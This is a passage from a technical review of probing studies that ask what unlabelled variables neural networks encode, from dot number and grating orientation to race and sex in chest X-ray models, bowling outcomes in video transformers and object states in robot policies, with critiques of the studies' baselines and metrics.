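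More dots usually cover a larger area, so a unit (a single activation in the layer) that responds to area can look as if it responds to number. To guard against this, Nasr and colleagues used three sets of pictures. One had dots of random sizes, another kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and the third used different shapes within an outline of constant area. A unit counted as number-selective if its response depended significantly on the number of dots, but not on which set the picture came from or on a combination of the two.

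In the last convolutional layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) passed. Each responded most strongly to one number and less to numbers further away, much like neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. More than half of these units preferred one or two dots. The researchers also trained a small second network to classify whether two pictures had the same number of dots, using the units' responses as input. It was 81% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

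The experiment didn't include an untrained network, so it doesn't show that the network learned about number by learning to recognise objects. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the same architecture random weights and ran the same test with the same pictures. In this untrained network, 12.8% of the units passed, a higher percentage than in the trained network.

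Jang, Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, also found units tuned to number in a different kind of untrained network. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), they took AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, and shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer, which keeps the weight values but destroys the patterns that training produced. The group published the full study in 2021. The university's summary of it, KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), adds that the responses of these units were enough to compare numbers, even when judging by the total area of the dots would give the wrong answer. An accuracy like the 81% in the matching task therefore isn't evidence of learning either, unless an untrained network does worse.

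Random weights can produce number tuning because some units in earlier layers respond more as dots are added and others respond less. Suppose a unit of the first kind has a response of 2n to n dots, up to a maximum of 20, and a unit of the second kind has a response of 30 − n. A later unit that adds the two gives 30 + n for up to ten dots and 50 − n after that, so it responds most to ten. With thousands of random combinations, some units will peak at each number.

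KAIST Breakthroughs describes this as the origin of the tuning in untrained networks. It may not fully explain the tuning in trained ones. When Nasr and colleagues removed units whose responses steadily increased or decreased as the number rose, the proportion of tuned units hardly changed, and accuracy on the matching task fell only from 81% to 77%.

### What the selectivity test measures

Zhang and Wu also repeated the test with more pictures for each combination of number and picture set.

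| Network | Pictures per combination | Units that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 7 | 9.6% |
| Untrained | 7 | 12.8% |
| Trained on objects | 20 | About 2% |
| Trained on objects | 80 | 0% |
| Trained on number | 100 | About 60% |

They conclude that the original finding came from using too few pictures and that the object network has no number sense. But if the units' responses had nothing to do with number, only about 1% would pass by chance at the test's significance threshold of 0.01, and both 9.6% and 12.8% are far above that. Adding pictures also makes the test better at detecting small effects of dot size or shape, and a unit with any such effect fails. The zero therefore shows only that no single unit responds to number alone. A linear probe that combines many units might still read number quite well, in either the trained or the untrained network.

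The last row shows that units can pass the strict version of the test. Zhang and Wu trained that network to name the number of dots, and it was right 95.6% of the time on new pictures of the same kind. When they made the dots' sizes vary 50% more, accuracy fell to 64.2%, and most of the errors were on pictures with more than four dots. Even a network with thousands of number-selective units may not judge number reliably.

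Units that are sensitive to number before training may also contribute little to a skill that the network learns later. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* describes a network that had such units before number training. Some of them still preferred the same numbers afterwards. Removing the units that kept their preferences left accuracy at 99.7%, while removing all the others reduced it to 25%.

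In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a follow-up study, Nasr and Nieder acknowledge that number-tuned units also appear in untrained networks. The presence of these units is therefore not evidence that learning to recognise objects produces a representation of number, though such learning may still contribute to one. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that groups of units in a trained AlexNet encoded the number of objects in real scenes, and that this encoding depended on training, since an untrained network gave different results. The paper suggests that learning to separate objects from their backgrounds may be responsible. Random filters may be enough for dots on a plain background, which are already separate, but not for a photograph of a crowded street.

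### Orientation in vision transformers

Unlike convolutional networks, vision transformers can combine information from patches across the whole image, starting in the first layer. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested how vision transformers represent orientation. Their models included DeiT III, which learned from category labels, and several that learned in other ways, such as by matching images to captions or filling in missing patches.

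Mohan and colleagues used gratings (striped patterns) at 36 orientations, with four stripe positions and five stripe widths. They trained linear probes to predict sin 2θ and cos 2θ instead of the angle θ, because a grating turned by 180 degrees returns to the same orientation. A probe predicting θ would have to treat 1 degree and 179 degrees as far apart, while sin 2θ and cos 2θ have nearly the same values at both angles. The probes explained more than 95% of the variance in every layer of every model.

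As a second measure, the researchers calculated the difference between the layer's two representations and the difference between the two orientations for every pair of gratings, then correlated these differences across all the pairs. A high correlation means that the layer arranges the gratings mainly by orientation. In most of the models, including DeiT III, the correlation rose over the early layers and then fell, even though orientation remained almost perfectly readable.

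A linear probe can read a variable from a layer even when the variable correlates weakly with the distances between the layer's responses. Suppose a layer has two activations for orientation that vary between −1 and 1, and another for stripe width that varies between −10 and 10. The distance between two gratings then depends mostly on their stripe widths, so its correlation with orientation is low. A linear probe can still read orientation exactly by giving the width activation zero weight. The probe therefore shows whether a variable is readable but not whether it is dominant, which the correlation does show.

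Mohan and colleagues suggest that features more relevant to the task dominate in the later layers. This is plausible for photographs, but the gratings contained no objects and differed only in orientation, stripe position and stripe width, so whatever dominated the later layers' responses to them must have come from those properties. Repeating the test with objects on photographs would show more directly whether category had displaced orientation.

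The untrained baseline matters here too. Mohan and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks only for OpenCLIP, which learned from images and captions, and they used the comparison to count orientation-selective units, not to judge the linear probes. Training increased the share of selective units in the early and middle layers and reduced it in the deep ones. The 95% figure for DeiT III shows that orientation is readable, but an untrained copy might score nearly as well, because a grating alone in an image is easy to analyse.

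The orientation of a stripe is also a different variable from the pose of an object. A small patch of the image is enough to show which way a stripe runs, and early layers represent this prominently. To tell which way a dog is facing, a network has to combine information from the dog's head, legs and tail and ignore edges in the background. This helps explain why Hong and colleagues found pose most readable in the last hidden layer, while orientation dominates the vision transformers' representations in earlier layers. To find out whether the animal classifier encodes the direction a dog is facing, researchers should therefore probe its late layers with pictures of dogs rather than stripes.

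## Personal attributes in face, text and medical classifiers

Researchers cannot assign race, sex or age at random, as a program does with an animal's position, so some of these attributes correlate with the label. This makes a probe's score harder to interpret. Researchers have still studied personal attributes extensively, because a network that encodes them raises concerns about privacy and discrimination.

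### Seven classifiers

Song and Shmatikov studied seven classifiers, including the gender classifier from which they recovered race. For each one, they trained a second network, with two hidden layers, to predict an unlabelled attribute from the classifier's last layer before the output.

| Input | Trained to predict | Attribute read out | Guessing (%) | Readout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Whether a mortality index is above zero | Age range | 16.0 | 32.5 |
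| Faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Gender | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 |
| Scenes (Places365) | Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 |
| Tweets | Author's age | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 |
| Yelp reviews | Review score | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 |
| Heads cropped from photos (PIPA) | Identity | Whether two heads come from the same photo | 68.5 | 88.0 |

Three of the seven attributes determine their labels, although Song and Shmatikov describe all seven as uncorrelated with them. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender, so identity determines gender and Cramér's V should be 1, not the 0.044 they report. Scene type likewise determines whether a scene is indoors, and the identity of a tweet's author determines the author's age. These three attributes are subclass variables, like breed under the label "dog" in the animal pictures.

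Both representations contained far more information than the training label, even though the attributes were not independent of it. Someone who knew only the gender of each face would do best by guessing the most common man for every man and the most common woman for every woman. No person accounts for more than 1.4% of the photographs, so these guesses would be right at most 2.8% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the readout. For scene type, the same reasoning gives a limit of 2.7%, compared with 31.0% for the readout.

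The missing untrained baseline is a more serious problem. The UTKFace photographs were in colour, and a network with random weights would probably pass on some information about skin tone. Random weights can also preserve differences between words, which might be enough to identify the author of a tweet. The scene and PIPA networks also started with convolutional layers pretrained on ImageNet. The results show that a non-linear network could recover the attributes, but not how much of this was due to training on the stated label.

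The same doubt applies to an experiment in which Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then used them to distinguish four races in new photographs. Accuracy was 62.0% when the training faces were all White or all Black, 60.9% when they were all Asian and 60.8% when they were all Indian. It was almost the same, 62.2%, for a classifier trained on all four races. So a classifier can encode race even if race never varied in its training data. It may have learned facial features that happen to differ between races, or it may have passed on colours, as any network would.

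### Reusing the features

Song and Shmatikov also compared trained features with a random start. They kept the convolutional layers of each image or text classifier, added new layers with random weights, and trained the resulting network to predict the unlabelled attribute. This training used only 2% to 10% as much data as the original task. The comparison network was trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

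The reused gender classifier was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the new network at identifying people, depending on the amount of data. The smallest dataset had roughly 1,200 photographs of 500 people, or two or three per person. Reusing the age classifier for tweets raised accuracy in identifying authors by 7 to 13 points. For race, the gain was 0.3 to 4.7 points.

On the medical records, reusing the classifier to predict patients' age range lowered accuracy at three of the five dataset sizes and never changed it by much more than a percentage point. These figures contradict Song and Shmatikov's statement that reused models always did better. Age range was readable from the classifier's last layer, but reusing the classifier didn't meaningfully help a model learn to predict it.

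These comparisons are the study's best evidence that training added useful features. The FaceScrub network did not use ImageNet weights, yet learning to tell men from women gave it features that also helped to tell individuals apart. The evidence about race is weaker because the gain from reuse was small.

### Suppressing an attribute during training

If the attributes were unnecessary, it should be possible to train a classifier without them. Song and Shmatikov tried two ways of doing this. In adversarial training, a second network (the adversary) learns to predict the attribute from the representation while the encoder learns to make it fail. The encoder and head minimise

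label loss − γ × adversary's loss

where γ controls how strongly training suppresses the attribute. The other method penalises the representation for containing information about the attribute, and also for containing information about the input in general. The table gives the accuracy of the readout, with accuracy on the original task in brackets.

| Original task and attribute | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Information penalty (%) |
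|---|---|---|---|
| Gender; race | 62.2 (90.4) | 53.3 (90.2) | 53.3 (88.2) |
| Gender; identity | 33.7 (98.8) | 30.2 (97.9) | 10.6 (97.7) |
| Indoor or outdoor; scene type | 31.0 (91.4) | 12.6 (90.8) | 2.3 (89.8) |
| Identity; same photo | 88.0 (77.3) | 70.0 (52.0) | 82.0 (29.6) |

Song and Shmatikov conclude that suppression either fails or damages the classifier, and that some tasks may be impossible to learn without encoding other attributes. The PIPA results fit that conclusion, but the scene results fit it less well. The information penalty reduced the readout of scene type to 2.3%, no higher than the label alone might allow, and lowered accuracy on the original task by only 1.6 points. The classifier evidently needed very little of the scene-type information it normally carried.

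A low readout after suppression can also understate how much information about an attribute remains. Song and Shmatikov trained another network to predict the attribute, then learned a transformation from the suppressed representations to that network's features. For adversarially trained representations, this raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4% for race and from 30.2% to 40.4% for identity. The identity result is higher than the 33.7% originally measured on the unsuppressed classifier, so that figure underestimated what a better predictor could recover.

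Suppressing identity in the last layer also left it available in earlier ones. With moderate suppression, a network that reused the first three layers still beat one trained from scratch by 7.4 points. Suppressing identity in the first layer removed nearly all of this advantage and lowered gender accuracy by 1.7 points, but at full strength it reduced gender accuracy to chance. The early features that help identify people seem hard to separate from those that help recognise gender. Consistent with this, Song and Shmatikov found that networks trained on gender and on race had very similar early layers.

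### Face recognition networks

A face recognition network has the opposite task to the FaceScrub classifier's, with identities as labels and gender unlabelled. Gender is then a shared variable, since many identities depend on it. Age is partly shared, because photographs of a person may cover only part of their life. The direction a person faces should be much less related to their identity.

Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, measured all three in two large convolutional networks trained only to identify people. Instead of probe accuracy, they estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the attribute. They trained a small network, T, to give high scores to a representation paired with the attribute from the same photograph and low scores to shuffled pairs. Their estimate was

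mean of T over true pairs − log(mean of exp(T) over shuffled pairs)

If the representation contains no information about age, true and shuffled pairs can't be told apart, and no T can raise this quantity above zero, apart from errors due to limited data. The better T distinguishes the pairs, the higher the estimate.

In the last layer of both networks, the estimate was highest for age, followed by sex and then yaw, the angle by which the face is turned to the left or right. This order agrees with how closely each attribute is tied to identity, except that sex might be expected to come before age. One reason it did not may be that a variable with two values can supply at most one bit of information, however well the network encodes it, while age has many possible values. Another network estimated the attribute values, so the comparison also includes that network's errors.

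Information about all three attributes declined during training, fastest for yaw and slowest for age. This gives some support to the older expectation that classifiers discard information they don't need to predict their labels, although none of the attributes disappeared. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so the experiment shows that learning to identify people removed some of the attribute information in features learned from objects. It doesn't show whether a trained face network contains more or less of this information than one with random weights.

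Face recognition networks also seem to retain information about lighting. Dhar and colleagues summarise work by Hill and colleagues, who found that one such network arranged its representations in a hierarchy, grouping faces by sex, then identity, then lighting and finally viewpoint. Photographs of one person therefore stayed close together, but their positions within that group still depended on lighting and viewpoint.

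*Challenging the Classical View* reports that a network trained to recognise facial expressions also developed representations of identity. The researchers fitted a new readout layer to two views of each face, chosen from the front, left and right, and tested it on the remaining view. A readout that had only memorised the pixels of particular photographs would probably fail this test.

### Race and sex in chest X-rays

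Whether a network uses an attribute or merely encodes it matters most in medicine, where a diagnosis that depended on a patient's race could do harm. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists are not known to do. They also found that a new output layer could predict race from the representation of a network trained to detect disease. They concluded that such networks were likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

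Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, argued that the last step doesn't follow. They repeated the test on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, with two controls that Song and Shmatikov's study lacked. One network had been trained only on ImageNet, not on X-rays, and the other had random weights. They froze each network and trained a new output layer to predict race. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

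| Training of the frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet objects | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A random guess would give 0.5, so the untrained network accounts for well over half of the apparent success. Training raised the scores by 0.04 to 0.12, but training on cats, cars and furniture helped as much as training on disease. Learning to diagnose patients therefore gave the network no special ability to encode race. It seems to have learned general visual features that a linear layer could combine to predict race. Results for sex were similar, with an AUROC above 0.90 for all the trained networks.

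Glocker and colleagues compare this kind of probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. The probe should detect race if the output layer uses it, but may also detect race when the output layer doesn't use it.

Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the disease network used these attributes. The main directions of variation in the network separated patients by disease and showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. They did show a pattern by age, as expected, because older patients are more often ill. A network trained to predict race and sex as well as disease was no better at detecting disease. Its AUROC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's on the disease network, so the disease network encoded race much less clearly than it could have. Some statistical tests still showed associations between race and the outputs, and Glocker and colleagues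 caution that their plots could miss weak effects.

How well race can be read also depends on where the X-rays come from. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) took diagnostic networks trained on images from one hospital system and tested them on images from another. The AUROC for race was only 0.62 on the outside images, and it fell to 0.57 when the researchers masked everything but the lungs, so some of the signal came from outside the lungs. The masking also lowered diagnostic AUROC from 0.74 to 0.70, so it removed useful medical information too.

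### Encoding and use in diagnosis

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied whether classifiers use the attributes they encode. They trained 3,456 networks on one X-ray collection, varying the task, the training method and its settings. For each disease and attribute, they compared how well a linear probe could read the attribute with how much the diagnostic error rate differed between groups. In networks that detected whether an X-ray was free of disease, the correlation between the readability of age and the gap in error rates between old and young patients was 0.82. The corresponding correlation was 0.71 for race in networks that detected fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detected a collapsed lung.

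A correlation across networks could arise even if none of them uses the attribute. For example, some training settings might make a network both encode age more clearly and perform worse on young patients. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that encoding does not imply use. Their stronger evidence is that training methods that discourage demographic encoding or rebalance the groups reduced the gaps in error rates with little loss of overall accuracy. At new hospitals, networks that encoded the least demographic information tended to be fairer than those that had the smallest gaps on the original data.

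However, these methods change more than the attribute. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* therefore proposes deliberately varying how strongly the attribute is encoded and measuring how fairness changes. An even more direct method is to remove the attribute from a trained network. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 patient attributes, ten X-ray findings and six frozen networks. They removed the part of the representation that a linear model could predict from the attribute, retrained a linear classifier for the finding, and recorded the drop in AUROC.

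| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Mean drop in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The easiest of the three attributes to read hardly affected the findings, while the hardest to read affected them most. The strength of the association between attribute and finding in the data predicted the drop. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, the odds of the finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among those without it. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. For the chest tubes and collapsed lungs discussed earlier, it is (1,253 × 15,871) / (1,943 × 170), or about 60. The absolute value of the logarithm of the odds ratio explained 50.6% of the variation in the drops, and adding the probe's score explained less than one further percentage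 point.

Removing race also barely changed the differences in accuracy between racial groups. The average gap between the best- and worst-served groups went from 0.071 to 0.070. Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' results. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to diagnose disease and compared error rates at a fixed threshold. Kim and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to six frozen networks, only one of which had been trained on X-ray diagnoses, and compared AUROCs. After the removal, a non-linear probe could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97, so a classifier with a non-linear head, or one whose encoder continued to train, might use sex in ways this test would miss.

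Even when removing an attribute lowers accuracy, the reason may be medical. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, the part of the retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If we remove age from a representation and the network gets worse at detecting glaucoma, it may have been treating old eyes as diseased, or removing age may also have removed signs of glaucoma. To separate these explanations, Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age and sex no longer predicted the diagnosis, and then repeated the removal. If the removal still lowered accuracy, the representation of the disease must overlap with that of age or sex.

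Removing age and sex lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of network and disease that Sharma tested. In one glaucoma dataset, where the healthy patients were younger, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.09. This drop disappeared after matching on age, although there were only 79 pairs. For an enlarged heart, a small drop remained after matching on age but disappeared after matching on sex as well. No setting had a remaining drop above 0.005, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. The test did detect an overlap between disease and age when Sharma added one to the data, so its failure to detect one elsewhere is some evidence that none was there.

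Sharma's conclusion that networks use age and sex can be reconciled with Kim and colleagues' results. Kim and colleagues found that removing age lowered accuracy by 0.012 on average. Their tiny figure for sex is an average over ten findings and could hide a small effect for one of them, such as an enlarged heart. Both studies suggest that a classifier uses an attribute to the extent that it helps predict the label in the training data. Sharma also found that fine-tuning a network on the small glaucoma dataset nearly doubled the correlation between its glaucoma scores and age among healthy eyes, without changing its AUROC. Training on labels can therefore increase a network's use of an attribute without affecting the usual measure of performance.

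### How much encoding a diagnosis needs

If a disease is more common in one group, some information about the group is unavoidable in a good representation, because the signs of the disease are themselves evidence of group membership. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, spell out what happens if training removes it anyway. If the representation has the same distribution in both groups, so do the diagnoses. The error rates e₀ and e₁ in the two groups must then satisfy

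e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of each group that have the disease. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the X-rays are.

This doesn't explain why ordinary networks encode sex as clearly as they do. Parikh and colleagues trained networks to detect an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, and their best probe predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.98. Suppressing sex during training lowered this to between 0.60 and 0.64, while diagnostic AUROC fell by only 0.01, so the diagnosis didn't need most of the information about sex. They also tried suppressing only the differences between men and women with the same diagnosis, which avoids the lower limit on errors. The gap in error rates between the sexes then fell from 0.10 to 0.02 for fluid in the lungs and from 0.09 to 0.01 for an enlarged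 heart.

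## Outcomes, intentions and physical states in models of action

A video can show things that a photograph often can't, such as whether an action succeeded or what the person was trying to do. Action labels usually leave these out. In Kinetics-400, a standard collection of clips from 400 categories of human action, a strike and a gutter ball are both labeled "bowling". The outcome of the throw is a subclass variable, like breed under the label "dog".

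### A strike and a gutter ball

Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, looked for the outcome of a bowling shot in the activations of a video transformer trained on Kinetics-400. The network splits a clip into about 3,100 tokens, each covering a small square of the picture for two frames. In each of its 12 layers, attention moves information between tokens, and an MLP then processes each token separately. Chereddy gave the network one clip of a strike and one of a gutter ball. The network labelled both "bowling", but its activations differed.

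A linear probe distinguished the clips with 100% accuracy at every layer, including layer 0. Chereddy rightly dismissed this result. With only one clip of each outcome, a probe can succeed by detecting the bowler's shirt or the colour of the lane.

Chereddy then subtracted the gutter-ball activations from the strike activations and measured the length of the difference. The length rose from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer, which Chereddy interprets as the network gradually building a representation of success and failure. But each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total, so activations often grow with depth. Tripling every activation would triple the difference between two clips, even if the network had computed nothing new about them. Comparing two strikes in the same way would show how much of the rise is related to the outcome.

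To find out which blocks produced the difference, Chereddy used activation patching, copying the output of one block at a time from the strike run into the gutter-ball run. The measure was how much of the difference at layer 11 this restored:

recovery = ± (length of the change that the patch causes) / (length of the original difference)

The sign is positive if the change points within 90 degrees of the original difference, and negative if it points further away. Across layers 4 to 10, recovery ranged from 37.7% to 54.4% for attention blocks and from 42.1% to 60.2% for MLP blocks. The MLP block scored higher in every layer except 10. Chereddy concluded that attention blocks gather evidence and MLP blocks combine it into a representation of success.

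The formula can't support that conclusion, because it counts changes in almost any direction. Suppose the original difference is (10, 0) and a patch produces the change (1, 5), which has a length of 5.1. The formula gives a recovery of 51%, although the patch restored only 1 of the 10 units. The percentages for the 14 blocks add up to 672%, so they aren't shares of the signal. Because Chereddy measured the effect on a late layer rather than on the label, the patching also doesn't show that the outcome influences the output.

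Another test, which did measure the output, removed the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the score for "bowling". The score fell only from 17.00 to 16.66 for the strike and from 16.52 to 16.50 for the gutter ball. Chereddy takes this as evidence that the network represents the outcome independently of the label. However, the test removed tokens that supported "bowling", not information about the outcome, so it shows only that the evidence for bowling is spread throughout the clip. The outcome may even have affected the original scores. Relative to "bowling", the runner-up category "throwing ball" was about nine times as likely for the strike as for the gutter ball, though still very unlikely. Any other difference between the clips could also explain this.

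Chereddy acknowledges that the findings rest on a single pair of clips and might depend on their backgrounds. Chereddy doesn't say whether the network started from weights trained on still images, as video transformers of this design commonly do. If it did, some of the difference may come from that earlier training and not from learning to label actions.

Settling the question would take many pairs of clips that show the same bowler, lane and camera angle but different outcomes. Researchers could fit a probe for the outcome to clips from some bowling alleys and test it on clips from others. Comparing the results with those of the same probe on an untrained copy, and on the image network if there was one, would show what the action labels added. To test whether the classifier uses the outcome, the researchers could find the average difference between its activations for strikes and gutter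 balls in the first set of alleys. They could then patch only the component along that direction in the second set and see whether the label probabilities change more than they do for random directions. They could also cut some clips just before the ball reaches the pins, because a probe that works only on the full clips may be detecting fallen pins.

There is other evidence that video transformers represent events. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) clustered the activations of several networks without choosing any variables in advance. In a network that tracks objects while they are out of sight, some clusters in the middle layers corresponded to containers and collisions. But tracking a ball hidden in a pot requires tracking the pot, so representing containers helps with that network's task much more than representing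 the score would help a network learn to label bowling.

### Intentions and goals

Intentions are harder to test than outcomes because a clip may not reveal them. *What Will I Do Next?* (2017) shows that a clip sometimes does. People grasped a bottle in order to pour from it, drink from it, pass it to someone or put it in a box, and a classifier could use video of the start of the grasp to predict which they would do. However, the researchers trained the classifier on the intentions, so the result shows only that the information is in the video. To test whether a network encodes an unlabelled intention, they would have to train it to label all four actions "grasping" and then probe it for the intention.

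Research on pedestrians has the same limitation. The network in *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) is trained to predict the label "crossing intention", which means whether a pedestrian is likely to cross the road.

Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, came closer to a direct test. They collected videos of accidents and had workers mark the moment when each action stopped going as intended. They then froze a network trained on Kinetics action labels and fitted a linear classifier to its features. The classifier had to sort one-second clips into intentional actions, unintentional actions and transitions between the two, and to find the transition in a longer video. *Self-supervised Learning for Unintentional Action Prediction* (2022) repeated the tests with a network that had learned without labels to recognize which clips came from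 nearby moments and in what order.

| What the frozen network had learned | Clips sorted correctly (%) | Transition found within one second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Playback speed | 53.4 | 65.3 |
| Closeness and order of clips | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| Nothing ("Scratch") | 48.2 | 47.8 |
| Chance | 33.3 | 25.9 |

"Scratch" presumably means random weights. If so, training on action labels raised the first score by 5 points and the second by 21. The second gain is good evidence that training helped, particularly since always guessing the middle of the video would be right 53.1% of the time.

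But a network could do well on both tests by responding to sudden falls, without encoding what anyone meant to do. The network trained on playback speed did almost as well as the one trained on action labels, which suggests that simple motion features explain much of the result. The network trained on the order of clips did better still, but it had learned from the accident videos themselves.

*Learning Goals from Failure* (2020) tested whether networks encode people's goals. People described each video with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game", and a linear layer tried to predict the three words from frozen features. With features from a network trained on action labels, the correct word ranked first 30.0% of the time on average, compared with 30.4% for random features. It was among the top five 63.2% of the time, compared with 51.3%. Training on action labels apparently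 helped narrow down the possible words but not pick the right one. Some descriptions also stated what went wrong instead of the goal. The evidence that action classifiers encode intentions is therefore weak, and none of it separates a person's purpose from visible movement.

Video networks don't seem to represent social interactions very well either. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) reports that a language model given captions predicted which social clips people find similar better than any vision model tested. The researchers then fine-tuned four video and image networks on 49,484 human judgments about which clip was the odd one out. The networks came to encode how pleasant, intense and dominant an interaction was, although the labels didn't include these qualities. People probably rely on such qualities when they compare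 interactions, which would make the qualities shared variables.

The missing information may be fairly basic. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) found that networks that represented people's three-dimensional poses more explicitly agreed better with human judgments of social interaction. Adding simple pose features improved most of the networks.

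### Object positions in robot policies

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn to do this by imitating recorded demonstrations. The training target is the movement, so other facts about the scene are unlabelled. These models usually start from a vision-language model, called the backbone, that has already been trained on large numbers of images and texts. A probe may therefore find a variable that the backbone encoded before it was trained on robot demonstrations.

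Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, fitted linear probes to all 33 hidden layers of OpenVLA, a robot model, while it moved a bowl to a plate in simulation. In most layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate at predicting facts such as whether the bowl was on the plate and whether the robot had grasped it. These scores are less impressive because the scenes hardly varied. Lu and colleagues note that every object except the two bowls started in the same place in all ten tasks. They also included facts that were true in as few as 1% of the frames, so for some facts 90% accuracy may be no better than always answering "no".

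Even accurate probes may be measuring something else. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, trained linear probes to predict how far a drawer was open or a tap was turned. They then changed the drawer or tap while keeping the robot's arm still, and calculated

gain = change in the prediction / change in the actual position

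A perfect probe has a gain of 1, and a probe that ignores the object has a gain of 0.

| Object and robot model | Error in ordinary use | Error in the controlled test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74.2 mm | 0.18 |
| Drawer, OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 0.15 |
| Tap, SmolVLA | 0.08 radians | 0.67 radians | 0.02 |
| Tap, OpenVLA | 0.06 radians | 0.65 radians | 0.05 |

If someone opened the drawer another 100 mm, the estimate from OpenVLA's probe would increase by about 15 mm. In an ordinary demonstration, the drawer moves with the arm pulling it, so a probe can predict the drawer's position largely from the arm's position. The same problem arises when a probe predicts an animal's size from its category.

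The low gain doesn't prove that the representations lack the drawer's position. When Kim and colleagues replaced 36 of the probe's ordinary training examples with controlled ones, its gain improved, although its error in ordinary use rose. The representations evidently contained information about the objects that the first probes hadn't learned to extract. The researchers also found low gains with general-purpose image networks such as DINOv3, so the problem isn't specific to robot models.

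Their design would also suit the bowling clips. Researchers could vary the outcome and the scene one at a time and check that a probe responds only to the outcome.

In a further comparison, Kim and colleagues changed the robot's starting position. Their probe's average error fell from 38.8 to 30.7 mm, but the robot succeeded in only 52 of 128 attempts, down from 106. Researchers therefore can't infer success from a probe's error. The result doesn't show that better encoding hurts performance, because the new position may have made the task harder.

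### Progress and failure

A robot model's activations can also help predict whether the robot will fail. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, labelled each moment of a successful demonstration with the share of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They fitted a linear probe to predict this share from the activations of π0.5, a robot model. If a task usually takes 200 steps, the expected share at step 100 is 0.5. If the probe estimates 0.8 at that point, the robot is behind schedule, and a large enough delay triggers a warning.

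In simulation, the probe had an R² of 0.83 for progress and an AUROC of 0.93 for failure. The same probe on the backbone, PaliGemma, reached 0.69 and 0.88, so most of this information was readable without any robot training. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning actions. However, π0.5 had also trained on 5,000 demonstrations from the simulator, so the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with the simulator's images. Elapsed time may also contribute to the AUROC, because failed attempts tend to run long, and a long attempt gets a higher failure score even if the probe's estimate never changes.

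On a real robot, the AUROC averaged 0.78 across tasks, but it was 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans change too little of the image to affect the activations much. Each task had only 20 attempts, so the figure for any one task is uncertain.

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes could predict success from the representations of two robot models and two general-purpose image networks, DINOv2 and CLIP. Predictions from the task, the time remaining or the robot's joint positions were substantially worse. The images therefore contained clues to success beyond those variables, and a network could encode these clues without learning robot actions.

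Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to choose among several movements that π0.5 proposed. This raised the success rate on a plate-pushing task from 26.7% to 44.3%, but didn't help on every task. The unmodified policy had the same activations but evidently didn't make full use of the information in them, even though another system could read and use it.

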